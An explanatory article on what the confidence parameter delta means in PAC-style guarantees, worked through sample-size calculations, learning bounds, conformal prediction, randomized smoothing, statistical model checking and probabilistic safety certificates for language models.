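# What the confidence parameter delta means in PAC-style guarantees

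## What does a PAC-style guarantee say?

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-style guarantee is a mathematical statement that, with high probability, a model learned from data makes few mistakes on new cases of the same kind. Two small numbers, epsilon and delta, make this exact. Epsilon is an upper limit on the model's error rate, which is the "approximately correct" part. Delta is an upper limit on the probability of drawing data for which the error rate exceeds epsilon, which is the "probably" part. Theorists first used such guarantees to work out which tasks a machine can learn from a feasible amount of data. The same mathematics is now also used to test the reliability of finished systems, including the safety filters that screen the output of language models.

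### The parts of the formula

A spam filter can illustrate the setting of a PAC-style guarantee. Messages arrive from a source that makes some messages common and others rare. This pattern of frequencies is the data distribution, $D$, and nobody needs to know what it looks like. Someone collects a sample, $S$, of $n$ independent messages from the source, each correctly labeled "spam" or "not spam". A learner, which is an algorithm, takes the sample as input and returns a model, $h_S$, that can label any message. The subscript shows that the model depends on the sample. The model's true error is the probability that it mislabels a new message from $D$.

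Write $c(x)$ for the correct label of a case $x$. The guarantee is then

$$\Pr_{S \sim D^n}\big[\,\mathrm{err}_D(h_S) \le \varepsilon\,\big] \;\ge\; 1-\delta, \qquad \text{where} \quad \mathrm{err}_D(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,h(x) \ne c(x)\,\big].$$

*Probably Approximately Correct Learning* (Schapire and Weyl, 2006), lecture notes for a Princeton course, gives essentially this definition and explains confidence as a "probability over all possible choices of the training set". The confidence level is $1-\delta$. A bad sample is one for which the stated bound on the true error is false, and the probability of drawing one is at most $\delta$. A certificate is the statement "true error at most epsilon, at confidence $1-\delta$", issued for one particular model.

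The formula contains two probabilities, one inside the other. The inner one is the true error, which is the share of new messages drawn from $D$ that a fixed model mislabels in the long run. The outer one is over training samples. Running the learner on a new sample of $n$ messages produces a different model with a different true error, and the outer probability is how often that error is at most epsilon. Even if epsilon and delta are both 1%, epsilon limits the share of messages that a model mislabels, while delta limits the share of samples that produce a model with a true error above epsilon.

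The notation sometimes doesn't show which random draw the outer probability refers to. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) guarantees $P(R(\hat f) \le \varepsilon) \ge 1-\alpha$ for a language model that saves computation by skipping its step-by-step reasoning on some questions. Here $\alpha$ is delta, and $R$ is the average loss on new prompts compared with the model that always reasons. The average over prompts is already inside $R$, and the outer $P$ has no subscript to show what varies.

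The inequality has to hold for every distribution $D$ and, in the classical theory, for every correct labelling $c$ in some agreed set. Its main attraction is that the user need not know $D$ or $c$. However, the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample, as Skalse (2023) states in *VC Theory Overview*. If spammers change their habits after the sample is collected, the guarantee no longer covers the new messages.

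### The 459-case test

The simplest certificate involves no learning. A tester wants to certify a finished model at epsilon = delta = 1%, using a sample of test data that played no part in building the model. The tester issues the certificate if the model handles $n$ independent cases without a failure, and otherwise withholds it. The tester still needs to find $n$.

Suppose the model's true error $p$ is above 1%. It handles one random case correctly with probability $1-p$, which is less than 0.99. Because the cases are independent, the probabilities multiply, and it handles all $n$ correctly with probability

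$$(1-p)^n < 0.99^n .$$

The tester wants $0.99^n$ to be no more than 0.01, so $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.01 / \ln 0.99$, which is about 458.2. The smallest number of cases that works is therefore 459, which gives about 0.00992, while 458 gives about 0.01002, slightly above the limit.

The tester does not need to know $p$. If the true error is 1% or lower, the certificate cannot be false. If it is higher, the tester issues a false certificate with probability below 1%. That probability falls as the true error rises, and a model with a true error of 2% passes less than one time in 10,000. Good models often fail too. A model with a true error of 0.1%, ten times better than required, passes all 459 cases only about 63% of the time, so a failed test is weak evidence that the true error exceeds 1%.

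The same number comes up in nuclear engineering, where engineers run a reactor simulation repeatedly with random inputs and want 99% confidence that the largest result exceeds at least 99% of all possible results. The arithmetic is the same, so Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, list 459 runs for this standard. In their other entries, lowering epsilon adds more runs than lowering delta by the same amount. In the terms used here, epsilon = delta = 5% takes 59 runs. Lowering delta alone to 1% raises the number to 90, while lowering epsilon alone to 1% raises it to 299.

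The required number of clean cases is roughly $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$. Because delta enters through a logarithm and epsilon is a divisor, raising the confidence takes far fewer extra cases than lowering the ceiling on the failure rate by a similar factor. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this approximation to show the limits of testing alone. At delta = 5%, the ceiling after $n$ clean cases is about $3/n$, so certifying a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion clean cases.

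A tester can also start with a fixed number of cases and calculate the failure rate they can rule out. After $n$ cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at confidence $1-\delta$ is $1-\delta^{1/n}$, which *CORE-RL* (2026) applies to control policies trained by trial and error. For 459 cases without a failure, the bound is 0.65% at 95% confidence, just under 1% at 99%, and 1.49% at 99.9%. Because the same results support different bounds, the tester should choose delta before looking at them. The tester can also allow for some failures by running more cases. To certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* requires 45 trial runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two, and 132 with three.

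### When the learner picks the model

The 459-case argument requires the model to be fixed before the cases are drawn. A learner, however, looks at the sample first and then picks a model that fits it. Schapire and Weyl describe a classroom experiment that shows the danger. About thirty students each invented a rule for labelling the numbers from 1 to 20 with a plus or a minus. The class scored every rule on the numbers 1 to 10 and kept the best, which got only 10% of them wrong. It did worse on the numbers 11 to 20 because the "correct" labels came from coin flips. With that many rules, one was likely to fit the first ten labels well by luck.

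*A Few Useful Things to Know About Machine Learning* (Domingos, 2012) gives the standard fix for a learner that chooses from a finite set of models $H$, called the hypothesis class. The sample is now training data, and the learner always returns a model that makes no mistakes on it.

1. Any single model with true error above epsilon fits all $n$ training examples with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, exactly as in the 459-case test.
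2. Suppose $b$ models in the class have a true error above epsilon. The probability that at least one of them fits the whole sample is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is below $b(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This step is the union bound.
3. Nobody knows $b$, but it cannot exceed $|H|$, the number of models in the class. The learner therefore returns a model with true error above epsilon with probability below $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

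Setting this last expression equal to delta and solving for $n$ shows that

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples are enough. Compared with the test of a finished model, the only new term is $\ln|H|$, which is the price of choosing after seeing the data. For a class of 1,000 models at epsilon = delta = 1%, the third step gives 1,146 examples in place of 459.

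That is a modest increase, but realistic classes are far larger. Domingos considers decision trees, models that reach a label through a series of yes-or-no questions, with up to ten levels and 100 features. At epsilon = delta = 1%, the bound requires half a million examples. By a rough count, nearly all of these examples come from the size of the class. A full tree of this depth has 1,023 questions, each with 100 possible features, and 1,024 end points, each with two possible labels, so $\ln|H|$ is about 5,400. Delta contributes about 460 examples. Making it ten thousand times smaller, one in a million, would add fewer than a thousand more.

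Domingos notes that in practice a small fraction of the half million is enough to learn accurately. The bound is loose because the union bound adds up the probabilities of all the unlucky fits as if they never overlapped, and because it allows for every model in the class, including those that no real problem would lead the learner to choose. The mismatch with practice is worse for neural networks. For infinite classes, theorists replace $\ln|H|$ with the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the class can produce, and Skalse points out that it grows with the number of parameters. The bound therefore implies that a bigger network needs more data, while in practice bigger networks usually do better.

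Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, get round this for some large models. They certify "judges", language models that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They freeze an existing judge and train only a tiny adjustment to it. Their bound uses the number of bits needed to write down the adjustment instead of the size of the class. In one of their examples, a judge with 32 layers gets a two-bit number per layer and one shared 16-bit scale, 80 bits in all. By their formula, this contributes about 63 to the bound, compared with 5,400 for the decision trees. With delta (which they call $\beta$) at 5%, they obtained informative bounds across five judges and four benchmarks without setting any data aside for testing, and the bounds were often close to the measured error. Each bound covers every model in the class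 at once, so it still holds if the model is chosen after seeing the sample. Domingos's complaint about looseness was fair in 2012, but it no longer applies to every large model.

### Confidence, frequency and belief

The learning half of this vocabulary goes back to Valiant (1984), who set out in *A Theory of the Learnable* to define what a machine can learn in a reasonable number of steps. Valiant used one parameter, $h$, for both error and confidence: with probability at least $1-1/h$, the learned program misses at most a share $1/h$ of the cases it should recognise. He remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise, and epsilon and delta are those two. For example, an urn might hold a huge number of marbles of ten kinds, in unknown proportions. By Valiant's bound, after about 2,900 random draws, there is a more than 99% chance, taken over the draws, that the kinds not yet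 seen together make up less than 1% of the marbles.

The term "confidence" predates PAC learning. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the confidence interval in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) as a way to estimate an unknown constant from a random sample. He asked for a rule that computes two limits from the sample and has a set probability, such as 99%, of enclosing the constant between them, whatever its value. A statistician who always follows such a rule will in the long run be "correct in about 99 per cent. of all cases", even if every case is a different problem. Neyman applied the 99% to the rule and denied that it was the probability that any particular interval, once computed, contains the constant. A PAC-style bound on the true error has the same structure but only an upper limit.

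Neyman's position depends on what "probability" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes the main interpretations, two of which matter here. A frequentist probability is how often an event would occur over repeated random draws, real or imagined. A Bayesian probability is a degree of belief. A Bayesian starts with a prior, the degrees of belief held before seeing the data, and updates it on the data by the rules of conditional probability to get the posterior. Neyman's own example shows the difference. The thousandth decimal of pi was unknown to him, but it is a fixed digit that no random draw produces, so the frequentist probability that it is a 7 is either zero or one. A Bayesian who has not looked it up can reasonably say one in ten. The derivations of $0.99^{459}$ and $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^n$ use only frequentist probabilities and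 no prior belief about the model.

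## What is delta the probability of?

Delta limits the probability of drawing a sample that leads the learner to a model with a true error above epsilon. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) describe delta as the probability of a "nonrepresentative sample". In their example, a visitor to an island tastes some papayas to learn which kinds are good. Even if 70% of the island's papayas are tasty, the visitor could happen to try only ones that are not. The chance of that is about six in a million with ten papayas. A learner trained on such a sample may label every papaya "not tasty" and be wrong about 70% of them.

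### A learner with one threshold

We can calculate the exact probability of a bad sample for a simpler learner. Points fall uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Every point up to some threshold $t$, which the learner does not know, is positive, and the rest are negative. The learner receives 100 correctly labeled points and returns a model that uses the largest positive one as its threshold.

Suppose $t$ is 0.6 and the largest positive point in the sample is 0.592. The model then mislabels the points between 0.592 and 0.6 and no others, so its true error is 0.8%. In general, the true error is the width of the gap between the largest positive point and $t$. It exceeds 3% only if none of the 100 points fell between 0.57 and 0.6. A single point misses that strip with probability 0.97, so, as in the 459-case test, all 100 miss it with probability

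$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.048 .$$

For epsilon = 3%, the bad samples are the ones that leave this strip empty, and delta is 4.8%. If 1,000 people each drew their own 100 points and ran this learner, about 48 of them would get a model with a true error above 3%. About half of the 1,000 models would have a true error below 0.7%.

In the lecture slides *Classification*, Boyd-Graber applies the same argument to a Californian who has moved to Colorado and is learning which temperatures the locals call "nice". The newcomer's idea of "nice" is too narrow if none of the sampled temperatures fall in the gap between the learned limit and the real one.

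The 4.8% is the probability that the learned model's error exceeds the 3% ceiling. For the same learner and 100 points, the probability is about 37% with a 1% ceiling and about 0.6% with a 5% ceiling. *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (Li, Zhang and Li, 2025) uses this relationship to turn a PAC bound into a distribution. It holds the sample size fixed, varies epsilon, and treats the resulting values of $1-\delta$ as describing how the learned model's error would be spread over repeated samples.

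### What varies and what stays fixed

In all 1,000 imagined trainings, $t$ is 0.6 and the points come from the same uniform distribution. Each training draws a different set of 100 points, so the model and its true error vary. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the learned model's true error a random variable for this reason. The learner doesn't know $t$, but the calculation treats it as fixed and would also give 4.8% if $t$ were 0.3. Once someone has drawn one sample and trained one model, that model's true error is a fixed number, either above 3% or not.

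Some learners also make random choices. Neural network training, for example, usually starts from random settings. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), a survey of learning with quantum computers, states that the outer probability then covers both the training set and "any internal randomization of the learner". *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) interprets the outer probability the same way for an algorithm that infers the rules behind a set of strings, and distinguishes it from the inner probability, which is over new strings. Because the outer probability also covers the training set, an engineer can't estimate delta by retraining many times on one sample with different random settings. The threshold learner makes no random choices, so 1,000 runs on the same sample would all give the same model, whether good or bad.

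Guarantees for a fixed model can look different because the ceiling comes from the data. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the following standard bound for a model $h$ chosen before the sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{err}(h) \;\le\; \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(h)$ is the share of the sample that the model gets wrong. This looks like a probability statement about the true error on the left. Seldin warns that the random quantity is the sample error on the right, and that the inequality really means the sample error is unlikely to fall far below the true error. Suppose a model's true error is 10% and a tester draws 1,000 cases at delta = 5%. The square root is then about 3.9 percentage points. The true error is 10% in every repetition, while the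 ceiling moves up and down with the number of mistakes in the sample. A sample is bad if the model makes 61 mistakes or fewer, because the ceiling then falls below 10%.

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, make the general point that the meaning of such statements depends on what one treats as random, which could be the training data, the model's parameters or future observations. The two examples here treat the sample as random.

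### For each model, or for all models at once

Many guarantees cover a whole class of models, and for these the position of the words "for all" matters. Write $B(h,S)$ for the ceiling on the true error of model $h$ that someone calculates from sample $S$. There are two ways to state the guarantee:

$$\text{for each } h \in H: \quad \Pr_{S}\big[\,\mathrm{err}(h) \le B(h,S)\,\big] \ge 1-\delta ,$$

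$$\Pr_{S}\big[\,\text{for all } h \in H: \; \mathrm{err}(h) \le B(h,S)\,\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

In the "for each" version, every model has its own set of bad samples, the ones for which its ceiling is false. Each set has probability at most delta, but the sets can differ, so together they may include nearly every sample. In the "for all at once" version, a sample is bad if the ceiling is false for even one model, and the probability of drawing such a sample is at most delta. This version is stronger and implies the first.

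An example from Seldin's book shows how much the difference can matter. A learner tries to predict from students' ID numbers whether their birthdays fall on odd or even days. Suppose there are 2,000 students and the learner sees 1,000 random draws from them. The model class contains every way of assigning "odd" or "even" to the 2,000 numbers, so it has $2^{2000}$ models. For any one model fixed in advance, the bound above holds at delta = 5% with a ceiling 3.9 percentage points above the sample error.

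The learner picks a model that matches every birthday in the sample, so the sample error is zero and the ceiling is 3.9%. But at least half of the students are not in the sample, and the model's predictions for them are no better than guesses, so its true error averages at least 25%. The "for each" guarantee is true of all $2^{2000}$ models, but the ceiling is false for the chosen model practically every time, because the learner chose that model to fit this sample.

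To get a bound that holds for all models at once, Seldin replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(M/\delta)$, where $M$ is the number of models. The upper bound for the birthday model then rises from 3.9% to about 83%, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2024) gives the general reason for using the stronger version. A learner can return different models for different data, so the bound on the gap between sample error and true error has to hold for all models simultaneously. If it holds for every model on a given sample, it holds for the one the learner picks, however the learner picks it. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) imposes the same requirement before applying a bound to a model picked from the data.

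The threshold learner's 4.8% also applies to a model picked from the data. The derivation needs no class of models because it is based on how this particular learner chooses a model from the sample. Complicated learners can rarely be analyzed this way, but a bound that holds for all models at once doesn't require such a calculation.

Ordinary English can hide the distinction, because "any" can mean "each" or "all". *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes a proof with "for any h (dependent on x or not), with probability at least $1-\delta$". The word order suggests the weaker version, but the proof limits the probability that the ceiling fails for at least one model, so it establishes the stronger version.

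The words "for every distribution" also belong outside the probability. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, write their general bound this way and describe delta as the probability that the bound fails because of an "unusual" training set. The distribution is fixed before the training set is randomly drawn, so delta is not an average over possible distributions.

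The definition has to introduce the sample-size formula before the distribution. In *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) and in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book, a single formula has to work for every distribution and every correct labelling. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* names the distribution and the labelling first and then says that a sample-size formula exists. Read literally, that would allow a different formula for each distribution, and a user who doesn't know the distribution would not know how many cases to collect. This order is probably a mistake, but it changes the meaning of the definition.

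### A ceiling that holds for every distribution

Delta has to hold for every distribution, so it is an upper bound on how often bad samples occur, and the actual frequency can be far lower. The threshold learner shows this when the points are not uniform. Palocz (2019) analyzes a similar learner in *COS 511*, notes from a Princeton lecture by Robert Schapire, and measures the gap next to the threshold by the probability that a new point lands in it rather than by its length. When the gap is measured this way, $0.97^{100}$ is an upper bound on the probability of a bad sample for every distribution of points.

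For uniform points, with $t$ at 0.6, the 4.8% limit is exact. But if the points can fall in only ten equally likely places, at least one of them positive, the learner's true error exceeds 3% only when all 100 points miss the highest positive place. This happens with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. The guarantee of at most 4.8% is still correct, but 4.8% is more than 1,700 times the actual probability.

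A bound that covers many learners can be loose for the same reason. Palocz lets the learner put its threshold anywhere between the largest point on one side and the smallest point on the other. The threshold can then be wrong in either direction, so the limit doubles to about 9.5% for 100 points and epsilon = 3%. This bound covers a learner that always picks the midpoint. If the points are uniform and $t$ is well away from both ends, a direct calculation shows that this learner's true error exceeds 3% only about 0.2% of the time.

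The union bound can add more slack between delta and the actual probability of failure. Suppose that $t$ is one of 1,000 candidate thresholds, spaced evenly from 0.001 to 1, and that the learner returns the smallest candidate that fits all 100 points. The bound for a finite class, in the form $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^n$ that Boyd-Graber also derives, limits the probability of a true error above epsilon to $1000(1-\varepsilon)^{100}$. Setting this limit to a delta of 5% gives an epsilon of about 9.4%. But with uniform points, the learner's true error exceeds 9.4% only if a strip of about that width next to $t$ is empty, which has a probability of about 0.005%, a thousandth of delta.

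Seldin's description of delta as a "confidence budget" helps explain the factor of 1,000. The union bound splits the 5% equally among the candidates, so each one gets 0.005%. This split would be right if the candidates failed on separate samples, but for candidates below $t$ the failures overlap almost completely. A candidate far below $t$ can fit the sample only if no points fall between it and $t$, in which case every candidate between them fits too. The bound also sets aside a share for each candidate above $t$, although this learner never returns one. The learner therefore uses only about one share of the budget. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* calls the union bound "quite crude" for models with very similar losses, and neighboring thresholds are a clear example. Analyzing this learner directly could lower the ceiling on the true error from 9.4% to about 3% while keeping delta at 5%.

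More data does not necessarily bring delta closer to the actual frequency. Li and colleagues trained models repeatedly on three learning problems and compared the spread of their errors with the spread that the PAC bound implies. The bound was loose for small samples, and the two distributions began to merge as the samples grew. But both distributions move toward the lowest achievable error with more data, so they can merge even if delta remains far too high. With 1,000 points instead of 100, the union bound for the candidate thresholds gives an epsilon of about 1% at delta = 5%, but the learner still exceeds that epsilon in only about one in 20,000 samples.

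Critics of PAC theory object to this pessimism. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) argues that real data are rarely the worst case, and cites experiments from the early 1990s in which learning was much faster than PAC theory predicts. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) explains that a PAC bound takes the worst distribution separately at each sample size. The distribution that is hardest with 100 cases may be easy with 10,000, so the bound may not describe any single distribution at all sample sizes. Both papers instead study "universal" guarantees, which apply to every distribution but let the constants in the bound depend on the distribution.

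This better describes how quickly learning proceeds on a particular problem. It is less useful for issuing a certificate, because the constants depend on the distribution, and someone who doesn't know the distribution can't calculate epsilon or delta. A PAC bound gives numbers that can be calculated in advance, but its delta may be a thousand times higher than the actual frequency of bad samples.

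## Which random draws does delta cover in different kinds of certificate?

Two certificates stated at 99% confidence both have a delta of 1%, but that 1% can refer to different random draws. It might be the chance of an unlucky training sample in one and of an unlucky batch of answers to a single prompt in the other. To interpret delta, a reader needs to know what was random, what stayed fixed, and what would make the bound false.

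### Bounds on learned models

A uniform-convergence bound is a guarantee for all models at once. Its usual form is

$$\Pr_{S \sim D^n}\Big[\,\sup_{h \in H}\big|\mathrm{err}(h)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(h)\big| \le w\,\Big] \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where "sup" picks out the largest gap between true error and sample error in the class, and $w$ is the margin that the bound allows. For 1,000 models and 10,000 training examples, the union bound gives a margin of 2.3 percentage points at delta = 5%. The training sample is random, while the class and the data distribution are fixed. The guarantee fails if the gap exceeds $w$ for even one model, including a model that the learner would never return. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) note that this makes it hard to get a margin below 1, which a bound needs to be informative. They contrast it with bounds for one particular learning algorithm, such as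 the 4.8% for the threshold learner, which fail only if the bound is false for the model that the algorithm returns.

PAC-Bayes bounds give the models unequal weights. Someone chooses a set of weights $P$, called the prior, without looking at the sample. The learner then uses the sample to choose new weights $Q$, called the posterior. In the version that Haußmann and colleagues present,

$$\Pr_{S \sim D^n}\left[\,\text{for all } Q:\; \mathrm{err}(Q) \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}\,\right] \ge 1-\delta .$$

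Here $\mathrm{err}(Q)$ is the average true error of models drawn at random with weights $Q$. The KL term measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$, and is zero if they are the same. The outer probability is again over the training sample only.

The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, but Haußmann and colleagues warn that they can mislead, because the guarantee holds even if nobody believes the prior and the posterior isn't derived from it by conditional probability. For example, the prior that Lamb and colleagues use to certify safety judges weights each adjustment by the length of its code, not by the chance that the resulting judge is good. Each extra bit needed to describe an adjustment halves its weight. An 80-bit adjustment takes at most 91 bits once the code also records its own length, so its weight is at least $2^{-91}$, or about one in $10^{27}$.

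We can think of such a prior as dividing $\delta$ among the models, with the union bound giving each model $h$ a share $P(h)\,\delta$ instead of an equal share. The one-sided bound for that model then contains $\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(M/\delta)$. For a weight of $2^{-91}$, the first term is about 63, the contribution calculated earlier for an 80-bit judge. A badly chosen prior gives a small share to the model the learner selects, which makes the bound loose but still valid.

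An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound is about an average over models, and this matters if only one of them goes into use. Suppose $Q$ puts 90% of its weight on models that never err and 10% on models that err half the time. The average error is 5%, so a certificate of "at most 6%" is true. But someone who draws a single model from $Q$ has a one in ten chance of getting one that is wrong half the time, and delta doesn't include that chance. Single-draw bounds do include it:

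$$\Pr_{S \sim D^n,\; h \sim Q_S}\big[\,|\mathrm{err}(h)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(h)| \le w\,\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

Both the training sample and the drawn model are now random, and the guarantee fails if the drawn model's gap exceeds $w$. Viallard and colleagues derive bounds of this kind and calculate that the change adds only about 0.002 to the complexity term for 5,000 examples at delta = 5%. Lamb and colleagues put all of $Q$'s weight on the judge they intend to use, so their delta covers only the sample.

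### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. An image classifier might return "cat or fox", with a guarantee on how often such sets contain the correct label. In the common "split" version, someone trains a model and then collects $n$ more labeled cases, the calibration set. Each case gets a score for how badly the model's output fits the correct label. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 901st smallest score. The set for a new case contains every label whose score is at or below the cutoff.

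The new case comes from the same distribution, so if there are no ties, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It falls at or below the cutoff with probability 901/1,001, just over 90%. In general,

$$\Pr_{\text{calibration set},\,(X,Y)}\big[\,Y \in C(X)\,\big] \ge 1-\alpha ,$$

where $C(X)$ is the set for a new case $X$ with correct label $Y$. As Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, point out, this probability is taken jointly over the sample data and the new observation. Statisticians call it marginal coverage. The trained model is fixed, and a failure is a single set that misses a single correct label.

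This $\alpha$ covers the random draws of both the calibration set and the new case together, so it is not a PAC delta. A 90% marginal guarantee alone would allow a method whose prediction sets were always right for 90% of calibration draws and always wrong for the other 10%.

Split conformal prediction behaves much better. Once the calibration set is drawn, the share of new cases covered is fixed, and theory describes how it varies from one calibration set to another. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) compares this coverage with a beta distribution that has mean $1-\alpha$ and variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the size of the calibration set. If scores have no ties, this is essentially the distribution of the true coverage, and ties can only raise coverage. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*,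 shows that the exact distribution depends only on $\alpha$ and $n$.

At a target of 90%, the standard deviation of the true coverage is about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration cases and 0.95 points with 1,000. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) reports that true coverage falls between 88% and 92% for about 96% of calibration sets with 1,000 cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calls that size sufficient for most purposes. By direct calculation, though, about 48% of calibration sets of this size give true coverage below 90%. The marginal guarantee allows this because it only requires coverage to be 90% on average.

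Checking the coverage on fresh data adds variation. On 1,000 new test cases, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, because both the calibration set and the test cases vary. An observed coverage of 88% therefore doesn't prove that the method is faulty.

A user who wants one calibration set to be reliable needs a guarantee with two layers:

$$\Pr_{\text{calibration set}}\Big[\,\Pr_{(X,Y)}\big[\,Y \in C(X)\,\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon\,\Big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

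This is called calibration-conditional coverage. It has the PAC structure, with the inner probability taken over new cases and the outer one over calibration sets. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) credits the result for split conformal prediction to Vovk (2012). The only change to the method is a higher cutoff. With 1,000 calibration cases, setting it at the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st gives at least 90% coverage for about 95% of calibration sets. The prediction sets are larger as a result, and cover about 91.5% of cases on average.

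If the cutoff is the largest of 459 calibration scores, coverage falls below 99% for fewer than 1% of calibration sets. This is the 459-case test applied to calibration data. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) applies the two-layer version to sets of states that a moving system can reach, and uses the beta distribution to calculate how many calibration cases a chosen confidence level requires.

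### Noise at one input, and simulated runs

Randomized smoothing certifies that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. It replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, which returns the label that the original gives most often when random Gaussian noise is added to the input. Let $p$ be the probability of that label under noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $p$ is at least some number $\underline{p}$ above one half, the smoothed answer stays the same for every change to the input smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the tester picks a candidate label, draws $n$ fresh noisy copies of the input, and computes a lower bound $\underline{p}$ with

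$$\Pr_{\text{noise}}\big[\,p \ge \underline{p}\,\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

If all 1,000 noisy copies get the candidate label, the lower bound $\underline{p}$ is $\delta^{1/1000}$. At delta = 0.1%, this bound is 99.3% and the certified radius is about $2.46\,\sigma$.

Only the noise is random here, since the classifier and the input are fixed. The guarantee fails if the sampled noise makes $\underline{p}$ too high, in which case the radius may be too large. Delta doesn't limit the chance that the label is wrong, because a classifier can be stable but mistaken. Delta also applies to each input separately, so someone who certifies 10,000 images at delta = 0.1% should allow for about ten whose lower bounds are too high.

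Certifying a whole population instead of a single input adds another random draw. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) does this for random, rather than adversarial, changes to the input. It draws a calibration set of examples and counts how many pass an individual robustness certificate. If 900 of 1,000 pass, its formula gives 95% confidence that at least 85.7% of all examples would pass. The remaining 5% covers the random draw of the calibration set. If the individual certificates also depend on sampled noise, some of the 900 may be false, and an overall delta has to cover those errors too.

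Statistical model checking uses the same idea for simulations. Engineers write a mathematical model of a random system, such as a piece of hardware with unreliable parts, and want to know how likely it is to violate a requirement. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, describe the approach as simulating finitely many runs and testing a hypothesis about them, in place of a numerical calculation of the probability. If $p$ is the true probability in the model and $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of runs, then

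$$\Pr_{\text{runs}}\big[\,|\hat{p}-p| \le w\,\big] \ge 1-\delta \qquad \text{if} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2w^2} .$$

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) gives this formula, but it writes $\delta$ for the margin $w$ and $\alpha$ for the failure probability. A margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence takes 26,492 runs. The failure probability covers the random runs of a fixed model, and a failure is an estimate off by more than $w$. It does not cover differences between the model and the real system, however many runs the engineers simulate.

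The stated delta can also be wrong for purely statistical reasons. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found that many tools use unsound methods that give incorrect results more often than stated. For example, if a violation has probability 0.1%, 100 runs contain no violation about 90% of the time. The textbook normal approximation then gives an interval from zero to zero, which misses the true value even at a nominal confidence of 99%.

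### Certificates for language models and policies

A language model chooses its words at random, and its prompts also vary, so a confidence level for its behavior can cover random draws of replies, prompts, or both. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful reply to a single prompt. One of their methods draws independent replies, labels them with a classifier, and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a probability. If none of the $n$ replies is harmful, the upper end of the interval is $1-(\delta/2)^{1/n}$, or 0.53% for 1,000 replies at 99% confidence.

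The prompt, the model and the sampling settings are all fixed. In one example, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0, where the choice of words is more random. A certificate for one temperature doesn't apply to another, and the 99% doesn't cover other prompts.

*BEAVER* (2025), by contrast, samples prompts but not replies. For each prompt, it works through the model's likely replies and adds up their probabilities, which gives firm upper and lower bounds with no delta. Delta covers the random draw of 300 prompts from a large collection of adversarial ones. *BEAVER* counts how many of these are "risky", meaning that the model provably breaks a rule more often than a set threshold allows. At 95% confidence, at least 46% of prompts asking for computer code were risky for Llama-3.3-70B. If this bound fails, the certificate overstates the danger.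 Raising the confidence to 99% lowers these bounds by only one or two percentage points.

The same paper reports that at least 42% of its privacy prompts are risky for each of five models. The 95% confidence level applies to each model separately. Each interval's lower end is too high with probability at most 2.5%, so by the union bound, the chance that at least one of the five lower ends is too high is at most 12.5%.

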